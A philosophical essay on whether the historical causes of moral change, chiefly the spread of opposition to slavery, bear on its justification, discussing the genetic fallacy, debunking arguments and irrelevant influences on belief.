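# Do the causes of moral change bear on its justification?

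## The distinction between how a view arose and whether it is justified

Moral change is a shift in the moral views of a large part of a society. Historians and social scientists study its causes, which include argument but also law, trade, war, religion and conformity. Philosophers also ask whether these causes bear on the new view's justification.

Slavery is the usual example. It lasted so long and in so many places that the historian Drescher called it "the perennial institution", a phrase repeated in *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Today nearly everyone condemns slavery, and most of those who do never reasoned their way to that view. They grew up where the law already forbade slavery and nobody they met defended it. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, writes that it "strains credulity" to suppose that any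 of us believes slavery wrong mainly because we reflected on it and found the idea reasonable. Had the same people grown up among Virginia planters in 1750, many would presumably have come to find slavery natural in much the same way. Hardly anyone concludes from this that the wrongness of slavery is in doubt, though it is harder to explain why not.

### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers of science were the first to have terms for this puzzle. Early writers on scientific method did not separate how a claim was reached from what supported it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon's tables of observations and Newton's deductions from phenomena both guided the search for new knowledge and proved it. During the nineteenth century, more philosophers came to think that scientists establish a hypothesis by checking its consequences. On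 this view, a hypothesis that passes the test is equally well supported whether it began as a lucky guess or a careful inference.

The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, writing in exile, introduced the English terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He wanted to keep epistemology, the theory of knowledge, separate from psychology. Actual thinking is vague and fluctuating, he observed, and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so no theory of knowledge could both follow it faithfully and be logically complete. He argued that epistemologists should instead give a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. His example was the mathematician, who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. Finding the theorem belongs to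 the context of discovery, and presenting it belongs, roughly, to the context of justification. In a passage reprinted in Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, Reichenbach says that epistemology constructs only the context of justification.

Karl Popper had drawn a similar line in German in 1934. *The Problem of Induction* (Popper 1959), an extract from the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, adopts Kant's contrast between questions of fact and questions of validity. For Popper, how someone comes up with an idea, whether a tune or a theory, is a question of fact for psychologists and is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". He thought there was no logical method of having new ideas, but that a logician could examine how they are tested afterwards. Scientists deduce consequences from a theory, check them against each other and against rival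 theories, and finally compare them with the results of experiments.

Reichenbach and Popper needed the distinction for different purposes. Reichenbach thought that all science rests on induction, the inference from observed cases to general laws, and he wanted reconstructed arguments that a philosopher could check against that standard. Popper rejected induction altogether and blamed its popularity on a confusion of psychology with logic. They disagreed about what justifies a theory but agreed that its origin does not. This is some reason to think that the distinction does not depend on either man's philosophy of science.

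Later usage is simpler than Reichenbach's. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach's context of justification was still mostly descriptive. The reconstruction had to keep the logical errors in a scientist's reasoning so that philosophers could find them in a separate, critical step. Most people now use the distinction to contrast two questions, which Aufrecht quotes from Sturm and Gigerenzer: "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" In this simpler sense, the context of discovery covers the psychological, social and historical causes that led a person or society to hold a view, and the context of justification covers whether there are good reasons for the view, however anyone reached it.

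Two questions can be different and still bear on each other. How a thermometer was made is a different question from whether its reading is correct, but a buyer who learns that the factory never calibrated its thermometers has a reason to doubt the reading. Saying that a moral view's origin and its justification are different questions leaves open whether one bears on the other. People who deny that it does often accuse their opponents of the genetic fallacy, the error of treating a view's origin as if it settled whether the view is true. Smyth reports that most epistemologists no longer accept a complete separation between origin and justification, even for science.

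The distinction is also hard to carry over from science to morals. For Popper, a theory's odd origin stops mattering because an experiment gives the same result however the scientist arrived at the theory. Nobody can run an experiment on whether slavery is wrong. People mostly test moral principles against their judgments about particular cases, and their upbringing helped shape those judgments too. So a cause that seems to belong only to the context of discovery can also affect the judgments used to justify a principle.

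### Four questions about one belief

Asked whether the modern view of slavery is justified, people may answer any of these questions:

- Is the claim that slavery is wrong true?
- Do good reasons for the claim exist?
- Do people hold the view for those reasons?
- Is the process that spread the view reliable?

The easiest distinction to draw is between a view's truth and its origin or justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who believes that the sky is blue because a horoscope said so. The belief is true, but the believer has no justification for it. Similarly, a Virginian of 1750 who opposed slavery only because a fortune-teller had warned that slaveholders die young would be right about slavery by luck, without justification.

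Epistemologists have standard terms for the difference between having good reasons for a view and holding it for those reasons. In *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, Silva and Oliveira define a person as having propositional justification for a claim when she has sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not she does. She has doxastic justification when she believes it and her belief has the right connection to those reasons. Someone who knows that Simon promised to be at home, and that Simon is reliable, has propositional justification for thinking he is at home even if she never thinks about it. Someone who has excellent reasons for a belief but holds it on a whim lacks doxastic justification. Plainer names for the two are "available" and "held" justification, though "available" applies slightly more broadly to a society, where it includes reasons that members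 don't yet have but could find if they looked.

There are many reasons to think slavery is wrong. Enslaved people suffer and want their freedom as much as anyone would. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature, but getting to know enslaved people shows that this is false. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, described much of this in his autobiographies. A person who has never considered any of these reasons, and who condemns slavery because everyone does, has justification available to her, but her view may not be based on it.

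Many philosophers give a causal account of what it takes to hold a view for good reasons. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Paul Moser's version, in which a belief rests on a reason when the person's acceptance of that reason causally sustains the belief. Suppose a woman learned to condemn slavery at six and read Douglass at twenty. If what she read would now keep her condemning slavery even after her neighbors had stopped, she holds the view for good reasons, although she did not first come to it through them. On a causal account, then, causes matter by definition to whether a person is justified in holding a belief, but the relevant causes are those at work now, which may no longer include the ones that produced it.

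A causal link between good evidence and a belief is not enough to justify the belief. Silva and Oliveira discuss John Turri's case of two jurors who know the same evidence against a defendant and both infer from it that he is guilty. One sees that the evidence makes guilt overwhelmingly likely. The other believes that it does because of a tea-leaf reading. Both base their verdict on good evidence, but only the first is justified. This complicates attempts to measure held justification by asking people for their reasons. Schools teach the standard reasons against slavery along with the view that it is wrong, and a pupil can repeat those reasons correctly, and even be moved by them, because they are the ones people are supposed to give.

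Reliability is a property of processes, not of individual believers. A truth-tracking process tends to produce a belief when the belief is true and not when it is false. If the process behind the modern view that slavery is wrong is "believe what the people around you believe", it has a terrible record, since it produced the opposite view for most of history. If the process is "believe what people believe in a society where former slaves can publish and their opponents can reply", it might have a better record. Both descriptions fit the same upbringing, and it is not obvious which one we should use to judge reliability.

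A process can also be poor when the believer's own reasons are good. Imagine a government that pays for the printing of an abolitionist pamphlet because it wants to ruin a rival's sugar colonies. A reader follows the argument, sees that it is sound, and changes her mind. Slavery is wrong, good reasons for thinking so exist, and she holds her view for those reasons. Yet the government would have paid just as gladly for a bad pamphlet, provided it sold. The reverse also happens. A child who trusts parents with good moral judgment gets the right view by a fairly reliable route and cannot state one argument for it. (Whether trust in the parents is itself a good reason is a matter of dispute.)

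### From one thinker to a society

Popper wrote about an idea occurring to "a man", and Reichenbach's examples are a mathematician and a physicist. Moral change involves millions of people, most of whom do not originate the ideas involved. The distinction can cover them too, because, as Jarrett Leplin points out, the context of discovery includes descriptions of how people scrutinize and judge ideas as well as how the ideas arise. Epistemology is left to determine what approval the ideas deserve. On that reading, the context of discovery includes both the abolitionist first thinking of an argument and the later spread of abolitionism through law and imitation.

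The causes that lead a thinker to a view are very different from those that lead a society to adopt it, but the two are easily confused. Smyth, drawing on the historian Hans Joas, notes that Sweden abolished torture in 1734 and Prussia in 1740, before the 1764 treatise by Cesare Beccaria that histories of torture often credit with its abolition. Smyth adds that the treatise itself mentions both cases. Beccaria's argument was also broadly utilitarian, whereas the emerging practice treated each person as having a boundary that the state must not cross. A philosopher who reconstructed the change from Beccaria's book would therefore get the history wrong, even though the book's argument is respectable.

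Whether a society justifiably holds a view depends partly on how many of its members do. Smyth suggests that a group's "coming to know" something can simply mean that a large majority of its members have come to know it. By that measure, a country does not yet know that slavery is wrong if a few thousand abolitionists have good reasons for their view and everyone else goes along, even if its laws are now right.

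That may be too strict. Most people believe that microbes cause disease without having examined any evidence, and few think the worse of the belief, because researchers have examined the evidence and check each other's work. Philosophers of science have defended scientific knowledge in roughly this way. The defense extends to morals only if something comparable supports the views that most people inherit. At first sight, law, imitation and social pressure do not seem comparable, since each can spread a false view as easily as a true one. The actual causes may also be hard to separate. Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress*, uses the example of abolition to argue that changes in belief and changes in institutions are deeply intertwined. If so, different members of one society may have come to hold the same view in quite different ways.

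### Change, progress and realism

"Moral change" is a neutral term that applies to a society that comes to accept slavery as well as to one that comes to reject it. Moral progress is moral change for the better.

In *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) distinguish a broad conception of moral progress, on which any morally desirable change counts, from narrow ones such as Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's, which counts only improvements that people bring about by exercising or improving their moral powers. A terrible tyrant's death from cancer is progress in the broad sense but not in Buchanan and Powell's. Their conception has its uses, but it makes the cause part of the definition, so one would have to know why slavery ended before calling its end progress. The broad conception therefore suits an inquiry into causes better. But even in the broad sense, calling abolition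 progress assumes that abolitionists were right about slavery, so the label cannot serve as neutral evidence that the process behind abolition was a good one.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives a weaker core definition, on which moral claims purport to report facts and some get the facts right, and treats independence as a commitment that certain accounts add. Independence is the part that matters for the question of origins. If slavery was wrong even when everyone approved of it, then a whole society can be mistaken, and one can ask whether the process that changed its mind was sensitive to the fact that slavery was wrong.

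Anti-realist views change the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes error theorists, who hold that nothing has the property of moral wrongness. For them, "slavery is wrong" is untrue however people came to believe it. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but hold that they depend in some way on minds. In the crudest version, a society changes the moral facts when it changes its mind, so there is little for the process of change to track. Subtler versions tie the facts to what people would think after full reflection, so a society can be wrong and how it reached its view can matter.

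Philosophers have taken three positions on whether the causes of moral change bear on its justification. The first is that they do not, because only the reasons for a view bear on whether it is justified. The second is that origins can undermine a view, because a belief loses its justification if the process that produced it does not track the truth. Arguments of this kind are called debunking arguments. The third is that origins can support a view, because some histories, including some in which argument played a small part, give reason for more confidence in the outcome. The first position rules out the other two, but a philosopher can hold the second and third together, as Smyth does in treating genealogy as a tool that can either undermine a view or support it.

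## The view that origins are irrelevant

People who think origins are irrelevant usually say so as an objection. When someone remarks that a moral view spread because it suited the rich or the winners of a war, they answer that this is the genetic fallacy. Writers commonly credit the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934), though the philosopher Mortimer Adler had complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 book review.

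The standard example is August Kekulé's proposal in 1865 that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later he told an audience that the idea had come to him while he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is not evidence for the ring, but chemists could test what the ring implies. If its six positions are equivalent, replacing any one hydrogen atom with chlorine should give the same compound, and replacing two should give exactly three different compounds. Chemists confirmed both predictions. In 1929 the crystallographer Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the ring in a close relative of benzene is a flat hexagon. Some historians doubt that Kekulé ever had the dream, but the evidence for the ring is the same whether he did or not.

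The distinction also had a political use. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that it mattered to Reichenbach, an exile from Nazi Germany, because it ruled out any difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. There can be no such difference if facts about the person who proposes a hypothesis have nothing to do with its validity. Moral argument needs the same protection. Without it, a slaveholder could have dismissed everything Frederick Douglass wrote against slavery on the ground that a former slave was bound to oppose it.

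### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the charge is short:

1. People can reach one and the same claim by many routes.
2. Whether the claim is true depends on its content, and whether good reasons for it exist depends on the evidence and arguments. Neither varies with the route.
3. So if a person or a society reaches the claim by a bad route, its truth and the reasons for it stay as they were.

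Abolition illustrates the first step. One person turned against slavery after reading scripture, another because she had escaped from it, and a third because his neighbors had turned against it. If how people came to believe that slavery is wrong determined whether the belief was true, slavery would have to be both wrong and not wrong. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) illustrates the second step with the belief that the cat is on the mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true, whether a priest or a convict holds it and whether it came from eyesight or a blow to the head.

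Klement also explains why coming from an unreliable process is such poor evidence that a belief is false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, still gets half of them right. Someone who learns that a belief came from one learns only that the toy gave it no support. To infer that the belief is false, one would need to know that it came from a process that does worse than chance, such as believing the opposite of whatever experts say. Klement thinks such processes are rare.

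The view that slavery is wrong spread in the United States for poor reasons. In the 1840s and 1850s, many white Northerners wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories mainly because they did not want to compete with unpaid labor. In the South, the Union army ended slavery by force, and later generations grew up unable to own slaves. Self-interest and military force are bad guides to right and wrong. But enslaved people suffered before anyone in the North worried about competing with them for work, and they would have gone on suffering if the Confederacy had won. Fewer people would then have condemned slavery, but the reasons to condemn it would have been just as strong.

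The argument applies equally to good origins. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. It would be a mistake to conclude that her position is wrong. If she had taken it at the cost of campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but it would be equally mistaken to conclude that she was right. Some logic textbooks define the genetic fallacy so that it covers only attempts to discredit a belief. Klement finds this strange, because the usual explanation of the fallacy, that origins are irrelevant, applies equally to attempts to support one. Anyone who uses the argument to show that abolition's less admirable causes don't count against it must also accept that the abolitionists' bravery is not evidence that they were right.

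The conclusion applies only to truth and available justification. Defenders of the first position can accept that a Southerner who condemned slavery only because the Union won lacked held justification, because this does not weaken the case against slavery. The third step is more open to dispute because it assumes that facts about the route are not reasons for or against a claim. Some philosophers deny this and treat a belief's origin as evidence that raises or lowers the probability that the belief is true.

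### White on learning what caused a belief

Roger White (2010) offers an explanation of why people find the origins of their beliefs so unsettling if those origins are irrelevant. *You just believe that because* begins with his belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also his ground for it. So having a cause doesn't discredit a belief, since the best-supported beliefs have causes too.

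White separates learning what caused a belief from being prompted to reassess it, and he doubts that causal facts can debunk a belief on their own. Suppose a woman discovers that she condemns slavery because her school board once picked the cheaper of two history textbooks. Troubled by this, she asks herself what is wrong with slavery. If she finds good reasons, she should go on condemning it, now on a better basis. If she finds only slogans, she should be less sure. But her reason for doubt is then the weakness of the slogans, which she could have noticed without hearing about the school board.

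Even a philosopher who keeps the two contexts strictly apart can allow that a cause sometimes matters. When a clunking noise leads a driver to believe that her car needs servicing, the noise is both the cause of her belief and a good reason for it. Ward, who takes this example from Larry Wright, reports that for Harvey Siegel and others, the noise counts as a reason because people have established separately that clunking is a sign of trouble. On this account, the cause of a belief can matter to its justification, but only as a premise in an argument that somebody still has to make. This position is more defensible than the claim that origins never matter, and many debunkers could accept it because they think they can supply the rest of the argument.

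White's explanation works best for beliefs that a person can check afresh. Such checking is harder for the woman with the cheap textbook than she may realize, because she will judge her reasons partly by standards she learned at the same school.

### Where moral tests differ from scientific ones

In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, a 2021 post for the Blog of the APA, Maarten Boudry explains that a belief's origin doesn't matter when the believer has independent justification for it. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry brought this up when other countries considered bans. The argument was bad because the overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on Nazi ideology. Similarly, someone who was drunk when he became convinced that there is no largest prime number can safely keep that belief once he has the proof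 in front of him. Boudry thinks that without independent justification, a belief's origin can tell us a great deal. People at a Ouija board feel that a spirit is moving the cup, but it is hard for them to go on believing in the spirit after learning that their own unnoticed muscle movements are moving it.

(Strictly, the truth about spirits or primes is the same whether or not anyone has a proof. Boudry's condition matters for what a person is entitled to believe.)

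Kekulé's ring easily meets the condition. His dream had no influence on how many compounds chemists could make, and their results could contradict his proposal. He had drawn the ring with alternating single and double bonds. Albert Ladenburg pointed out that such a ring should give four compounds, but chemists found only three, and Kekulé had to revise his account.

Moral principles are not tested by experiment, as the hypothesis from Kekulé's dream was. Instead, people adjust their principles and their intuitions about cases until the two fit together, a result that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Take the principle that nobody may own another person, and the case of a house servant whose owner treats him kindly. A modern reader thinks the ownership is wrong even here, so the principle passes. A planter in 1750, testing the principle that superior people may own inferior ones,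 would have seen nothing wrong with the same case, so his principle would have passed too. Each of them got both the principle and the intuition from the same upbringing, so the intuition was not an independent test of the principle.

The modern reader may still be right, but the fit between her principle and her intuition supports the principle much less than a successful experiment supports a hypothesis. If war or economic interest changed both at once, she cannot use one as an independent check on the other.

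### What defenders can reply

Some moral tests require little more than consistency. In 1775 Samuel Johnson asked why the loudest demands for liberty came from the owners of slaves, and a reader can see the inconsistency without sympathizing with abolition. A year later, some slaveholders signed a declaration that all men are created equal. They also thought it monstrous to take one of their own children from its mother. Neither the Civil War nor Northern worries about wages produced these convictions, so abolitionists who argued from them were using a test that the later change in opinion had not shaped.

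However, someone whose practice contradicts a principle can restore consistency by rejecting the principle. In 1848 John C. Calhoun, the leading defender of slavery in the United States Senate, told his colleagues that the Declaration of Independence's statement about equality was false. This made him more consistent than the slaveholders who had signed the Declaration. The argument from consistency led him to reject in public a principle that most of his countrymen revered, but it could not by itself make him give up slavery.

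Other tests rest on non-moral facts. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright announced that slaves who ran away were suffering from a mental disease. A doctor could have found out that this was false by asking them why they ran, whatever he had grown up thinking about slavery. Aristotle's belief in natural slaves fails in much the same way. Defenders of slavery relied heavily on such claims and had much less to say without them. An abolitionist still needs a moral premise to conclude that holding people in slavery is wrong because they want to be free. But the premise can be modest, such as that a person's suffering counts against whatever causes it, and slaveholders accepted that in most other parts of life.

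Defenders can also attack the contrast from the other side, since scientific tests depend on training too. Lonsdale's X-ray measurements would have meant nothing to someone who had never studied crystallography, and she learned to interpret them from people with theories of their own. If a test were worthless whenever education had shaped the person applying it, there would be no science. (Smyth puts the comparison with science to a different use, in support of moral views that spread without much argument.)

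This last reply is right, but a large difference of degree remains. Lonsdale's training taught her how to read the measurements, not what they would be, and a crystallographer who hoped for a different answer would have had the same numbers to work with. Moral education tends to teach the method and the answer together, though it does not always succeed. Sarah and Angelina Grimké, for example, grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston and became two of the best-known abolitionists in the country.

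The objection that arguments from origins commit the genetic fallacy works better for some moral views than for others. The case against slavery rests largely on facts about enslaved people and on convictions much older than abolition, so its defenders need not worry much about how the view spread. Defenders of a view supported mainly by intuitions that arose along with it would have more reason to worry.

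### Kuhn's criticism and the several senses of the distinction

People who want to keep discovery and justification apart take a slight risk in pointing out that science depends on training, because Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, came to doubt the distinction partly by looking at how scientists actually work. He discussed it briefly at the start of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in a passage that *The good old discovery-justification distinction* (García and Ilcic, 2025) reprints. Kuhn says that he was brought up on such distinctions and for years took them to be about the nature of knowledge. When he tried to apply them to the situations in which people gain and accept knowledge, they seemed "extraordinarily problematic". He came to think that they were part of a theory of what knowledge is, rather than neutral tools for studying it, and that historians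 were entitled to test that theory like any other. He added that this circularity did not make the distinctions invalid.

Kuhn's complaint about the distinction between discovery and justification also applies to morals. Someone who uses this distinction to dismiss the history of abolition has already adopted a theory of justification in which history plays no part. That theory may be correct, but the debunker disputes it, so calling the debunker's argument a genetic fallacy cannot settle the dispute.

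Kuhn also thought that conditions outside science may influence the alternatives open to someone trying to end a scientific crisis, and he gave Copernicus and the calendar as an example (quoted in Hoyningen-Huene 2025, *Pablo Melogno and Thomas Kuhn*). Even with a perfectly fair test, people can choose only among the options that someone has proposed. In a society where nobody has proposed abolition, careful thinkers may spend their lives comparing better and worse ways of treating slaves.

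Scholars disagree about how much of the distinction Kuhn meant to reject. Hoyningen-Huene calls the 1962 passage "absolutely enigmatic" and admits that he left it out of his first paper on the subject because he did not understand it. Kuhn's longest discussion came in lectures in 1984, and Hoyningen-Huene agrees with the philosopher Pablo Melogno that Kuhn found the distinction unacceptable because it did not fit the results of historical research. Aufrecht (2010) reads Kuhn as rejecting some versions of the distinction and accepting others, including the difference between what is and what ought to be.

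One problem is that the terms "discovery" and "justification" cover several distinctions, which Hoyningen-Huene separated in papers published in 1987 and 2006. Some philosophers treat discovery and justification as successive stages, in which a scientist first has an idea and then tests it. This fits abolition badly, because abolitionists were still working out their arguments and meeting new objections while opinion changed around them. Others, as García and Ilcic note, treat discovery as a subject for empirical study and justification as a matter of logic. But much of the case against slavery consists of facts about how enslaved people lived, which logic alone cannot supply. The distinction can also be used to divide work among academic disciplines, with historians and psychologists studying causes and philosophers handling evaluation. Douglass's autobiographies are hard to place in this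 division, because they turned readers against slavery and are also evidence of what slavery was like.

In *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn* (2006), Hoyningen-Huene finds beneath these versions a core distinction between describing what happened and evaluating a claim, which he believes nobody has attacked. For moral change, this version holds up best. However, Aufrecht reports that Hoyningen-Huene leaves open whether evaluating a claim requires historical information. The strong form of the genetic fallacy charge holds only if it never does.

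## The view that origins are evidence of reliability

If part of the case for a claim is that people believe it, we need historical information to evaluate the claim. For example, people say that slavery must be wrong because every country has now outlawed it, or because anyone can see that it is wrong. Both arguments appeal to people's attitudes to slavery rather than to slavery itself, and how strongly those attitudes support the claim depends on where people got them.

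Philosophers who think that origins can undermine a view have a basic reply to the charge of genetic fallacy. They agree that a view's origin does not settle whether it is true. They claim only that the origin can show how strongly the fact that people hold the view, or find it obvious, supports it.

### From a belief to its best explanation

Klement thinks that a good origin can be strong evidence that a belief is true, although a bad origin is poor evidence that a belief is false. He imagines being sure that the 2004 Summer Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He knows that he doesn't form beliefs about such things by guessing. The best explanation of his conviction is that he got it from a newspaper or some other reliable source, so it is probably right. His only evidence is the fact that he has the belief and his knowledge of how he usually forms beliefs of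 that kind.

The same inference can be made in ethics. People's moral intuitions are fairly similar, and someone might argue that this is best explained by moral truths that people can somehow detect. Klement does not endorse this argument, but he suspects that moral realists who give weight to intuitions often rely on something like it. An opponent can answer by offering a better explanation of the intuitions, such as upbringing or economic interest. Klement thinks this reply is perfectly good reasoning, even though it looks like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the argument it answers was already about where the intuitions came from. The opponent has shown only that this way of supporting the intuitions fails, not that the intuitions are mistaken.

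Today's consensus that slavery is wrong may have formed because people learned what enslaved people went through and drew that conclusion from it. It may instead have formed because the slaveholding states lost a war and people then conformed. If war and conformity explain the consensus just as well, the consensus itself is little evidence that slavery is wrong.

### Kahane's schema

The philosopher Guy Kahane set out a standard form for debunking arguments. As Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, presents it, such an argument has two premises and a conclusion:

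- Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person believes a claim.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief in the claim is unjustified.

Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin fits the schema, as does a mother who would admire anything her son did.

The causal premise is hard to establish because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. Kahane requires the process to explain the belief so fully that nothing that does track the truth also helps explain it. He discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx developed his theory of alienation because he had a painful skin disease. Even if the disease prompted the theory, Marx may then have found good reasons for it, and those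 reasons may have kept him convinced. Similarly, a debunker of Northern opposition to slavery must show both that many white Northerners first turned against it because they feared for their wages and that nothing they later read or saw contributed to their opposition.

The conclusion concerns only held justification, so good reasons for the claim may still be available. But Kahane points out that in ethics people often run out of reasons. Most people asked why pain is bad can say only that it obviously is. If someone debunks that intuition, they have no other reason to think the claim true, and so no motive to look for one. People who condemn slavery are in a better position, since they need to rely on intuition only for a modest premise, such as that suffering matters.

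Kahane adds that the schema presupposes something like moral realism, since a process can miss only truths that do not depend on our attitudes.

Critics often complain that schemas of this kind are valid but uninformative. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, points out that they don't specify what makes a process defective, and that attempts to specify this tend to condemn respectable beliefs. Richard Joyce, for example, proposed that a belief is undermined when a complete explanation of it does not presuppose that it is true. This would undermine the chemist Lavoisier's belief in the caloric theory of heat, since the theory is false and no correct explanation of his belief presupposes its truth. But Lavoisier had good evidence for the theory and was justified in believing it.

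### Working out how much a belief counts

Probabilities help clarify what it means for a process to track the truth. Suppose an inquirer has no view on some moral claim and gives it a probability of 0.5. She then learns that a society believes it. How much this should change her probability depends on how likely the society was to believe the claim if it is true, and how likely if it is false.

If a society has a 0.9 chance of coming to believe a true moral claim and a 0.3 chance of coming to believe a false one, then out of 50 true claims and 50 false ones, it comes to believe 45 and 15. Since 45 of those 60 claims are true, the society's belief in a claim raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.75. If the chance is also 0.9 for false claims, the society believes 45 true claims and 45 false ones, and the probability stays at 0.5.

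| Process behind the belief | Chance of the belief if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the truth | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Ignores the truth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Equally likely to be either of these | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tracks falsehood | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

In these terms, if a debunking argument succeeds, someone who went up from 0.5 to 0.75 on learning what a society believes should have stayed at 0.5. The argument returns her to her prior, the probability she gave the claim beforehand, so if she had started at 0.8, she would go back to 0.8. It does not show that the claim is false. A debunking story that is only half convincing removes only part of the support, as the figure of 0.6 shows.

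To make a belief less probable than its prior, a debunker would have to show that it came from a process that favors false beliefs. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, criticizes Kahane and others for overlooking this possibility. He imagines a driver who believes that her tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If she learns that the wire to the gauge has come loose, she should suspend judgment. If she learns that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, she should conclude that the tank is empty. McBrayer is right in principle, but moral examples are hard to find, because someone would already have to know many of the right answers to show that a society reliably gets moral questions wrong.

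An inquirer may also have an argument for the claim. A judge unaffected by the process that produced the society's belief would find the argument sound with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the judge finds it sound, the probability of the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by the same arithmetic, even if the society's belief counts for nothing. If the belief is also good evidence, and independent of the argument, the two together give about 0.92. Debunking the belief then lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.8. With a strong enough independent argument, the belief's origin makes almost no difference. If the argument alone justified 0.99, the society's belief could raise that only to 0.997.

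However, the people judging the argument must be independent of the process that gave them the belief. Suppose the same process also shaped which arguments they find sound, so that they would approve of this one with probability 0.8 whether the claim is true or false. Their approval then adds no evidence for the claim. The planter of 1750 was in this position, since the same upbringing gave him both his principle and the intuitions he tested it against.

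Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the point about independent reasons informally, much as Boudry does, in his blog post *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). He says that people need to pay attention to where an idea came from when they lack clear-cut evidence for it. He also warns that the person judging the idea is usually the believer herself, who may not be independent. People find support everywhere for ideas they already have, so someone who stops trusting a source should be very suspicious if everything she learned from it still seems right. She shouldn't just adopt the opposite opinions either, because an untrustworthy source is not wrong about everything.

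### Judging reliability without assuming the answer

The chances in these examples are invented. Getting real ones requires estimating how reliable a process is without assuming that its conclusions are correct. A modern reader might reason that her society is a good judge of moral questions because it condemns slavery and slavery is wrong. A planter who thought slavery was permissible could have used the same reasoning to conclude that his own society was a good judge.

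Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) illustrates the mistake with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. One volunteer finds the data compelling and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to say that half of the volunteers saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them toward a particular reading of the data, and that they can't tell which half she was in. She can't reassure herself by reasoning that pets do help, that she believes they do, and that she must therefore have seen the ordinary video, because she may have misjudged whether pets help.

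She would be breaking the independence requirement, the rule that one must assess a belief's reliability without assuming the belief is true. David Christensen had defended such a rule for disagreements. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill and arrive at different shares. Neither may dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from his own.

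Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it helped to produce a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Practically every belief has some irrelevant influences, and most of them are harmless. On her proposal, a person should lose confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford's graduates tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard's tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen thought the two universities equally good. Vavova argues that he should therefore be less confident in his own view, since one of them must have misled its students and he has no independent reason to think it was Harvard.

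The case would be different if Harvard's W. V. Quine had been a spellbinding teacher and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a dull one. Cohen could then have suspected, without taking a side on the distinction, that Harvard's students were following their teacher instead of the arguments.

Whether a person condemns slavery also depends heavily on where and when she grew up, so the modern reader needs something like the difference between Quine and Ayer, and can find it in the history of the slavery debate. In 1835 a crowd in Charleston broke into the post office and burned abolitionist pamphlets. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which kept most of the people who knew slavery best from writing about it. A society that burns pamphlets and silences witnesses is a worse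 judge of the question they address, and the modern reader can see this without first assuming that slavery is wrong.

Sometimes the independent reasons for doubt are too weak to justify giving up a belief but strong enough to be worrying. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases. A historian of medicine, apolitical herself but the daughter of a prominent communist, concludes from newly found documents that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague in the 1930s. A friend suggests that her upbringing made her want to believe it. Yarandi thinks that a remark like this may not give her sufficient reason to drop her conclusion, but does give her a reason to recheck it. Much of what people find out about the causes of their moral views is probably like this. The woman with the cheap textbook has a reason to look at the case against slavery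 again, but hardly any reason to stop condemning slavery in the meantime.

### When the fault may lie in the reasoning

Checking helps only if the person checking can still reason properly. Philosophers disagree about how someone should respond to "higher-order evidence", which is evidence about how well she has handled her other evidence.

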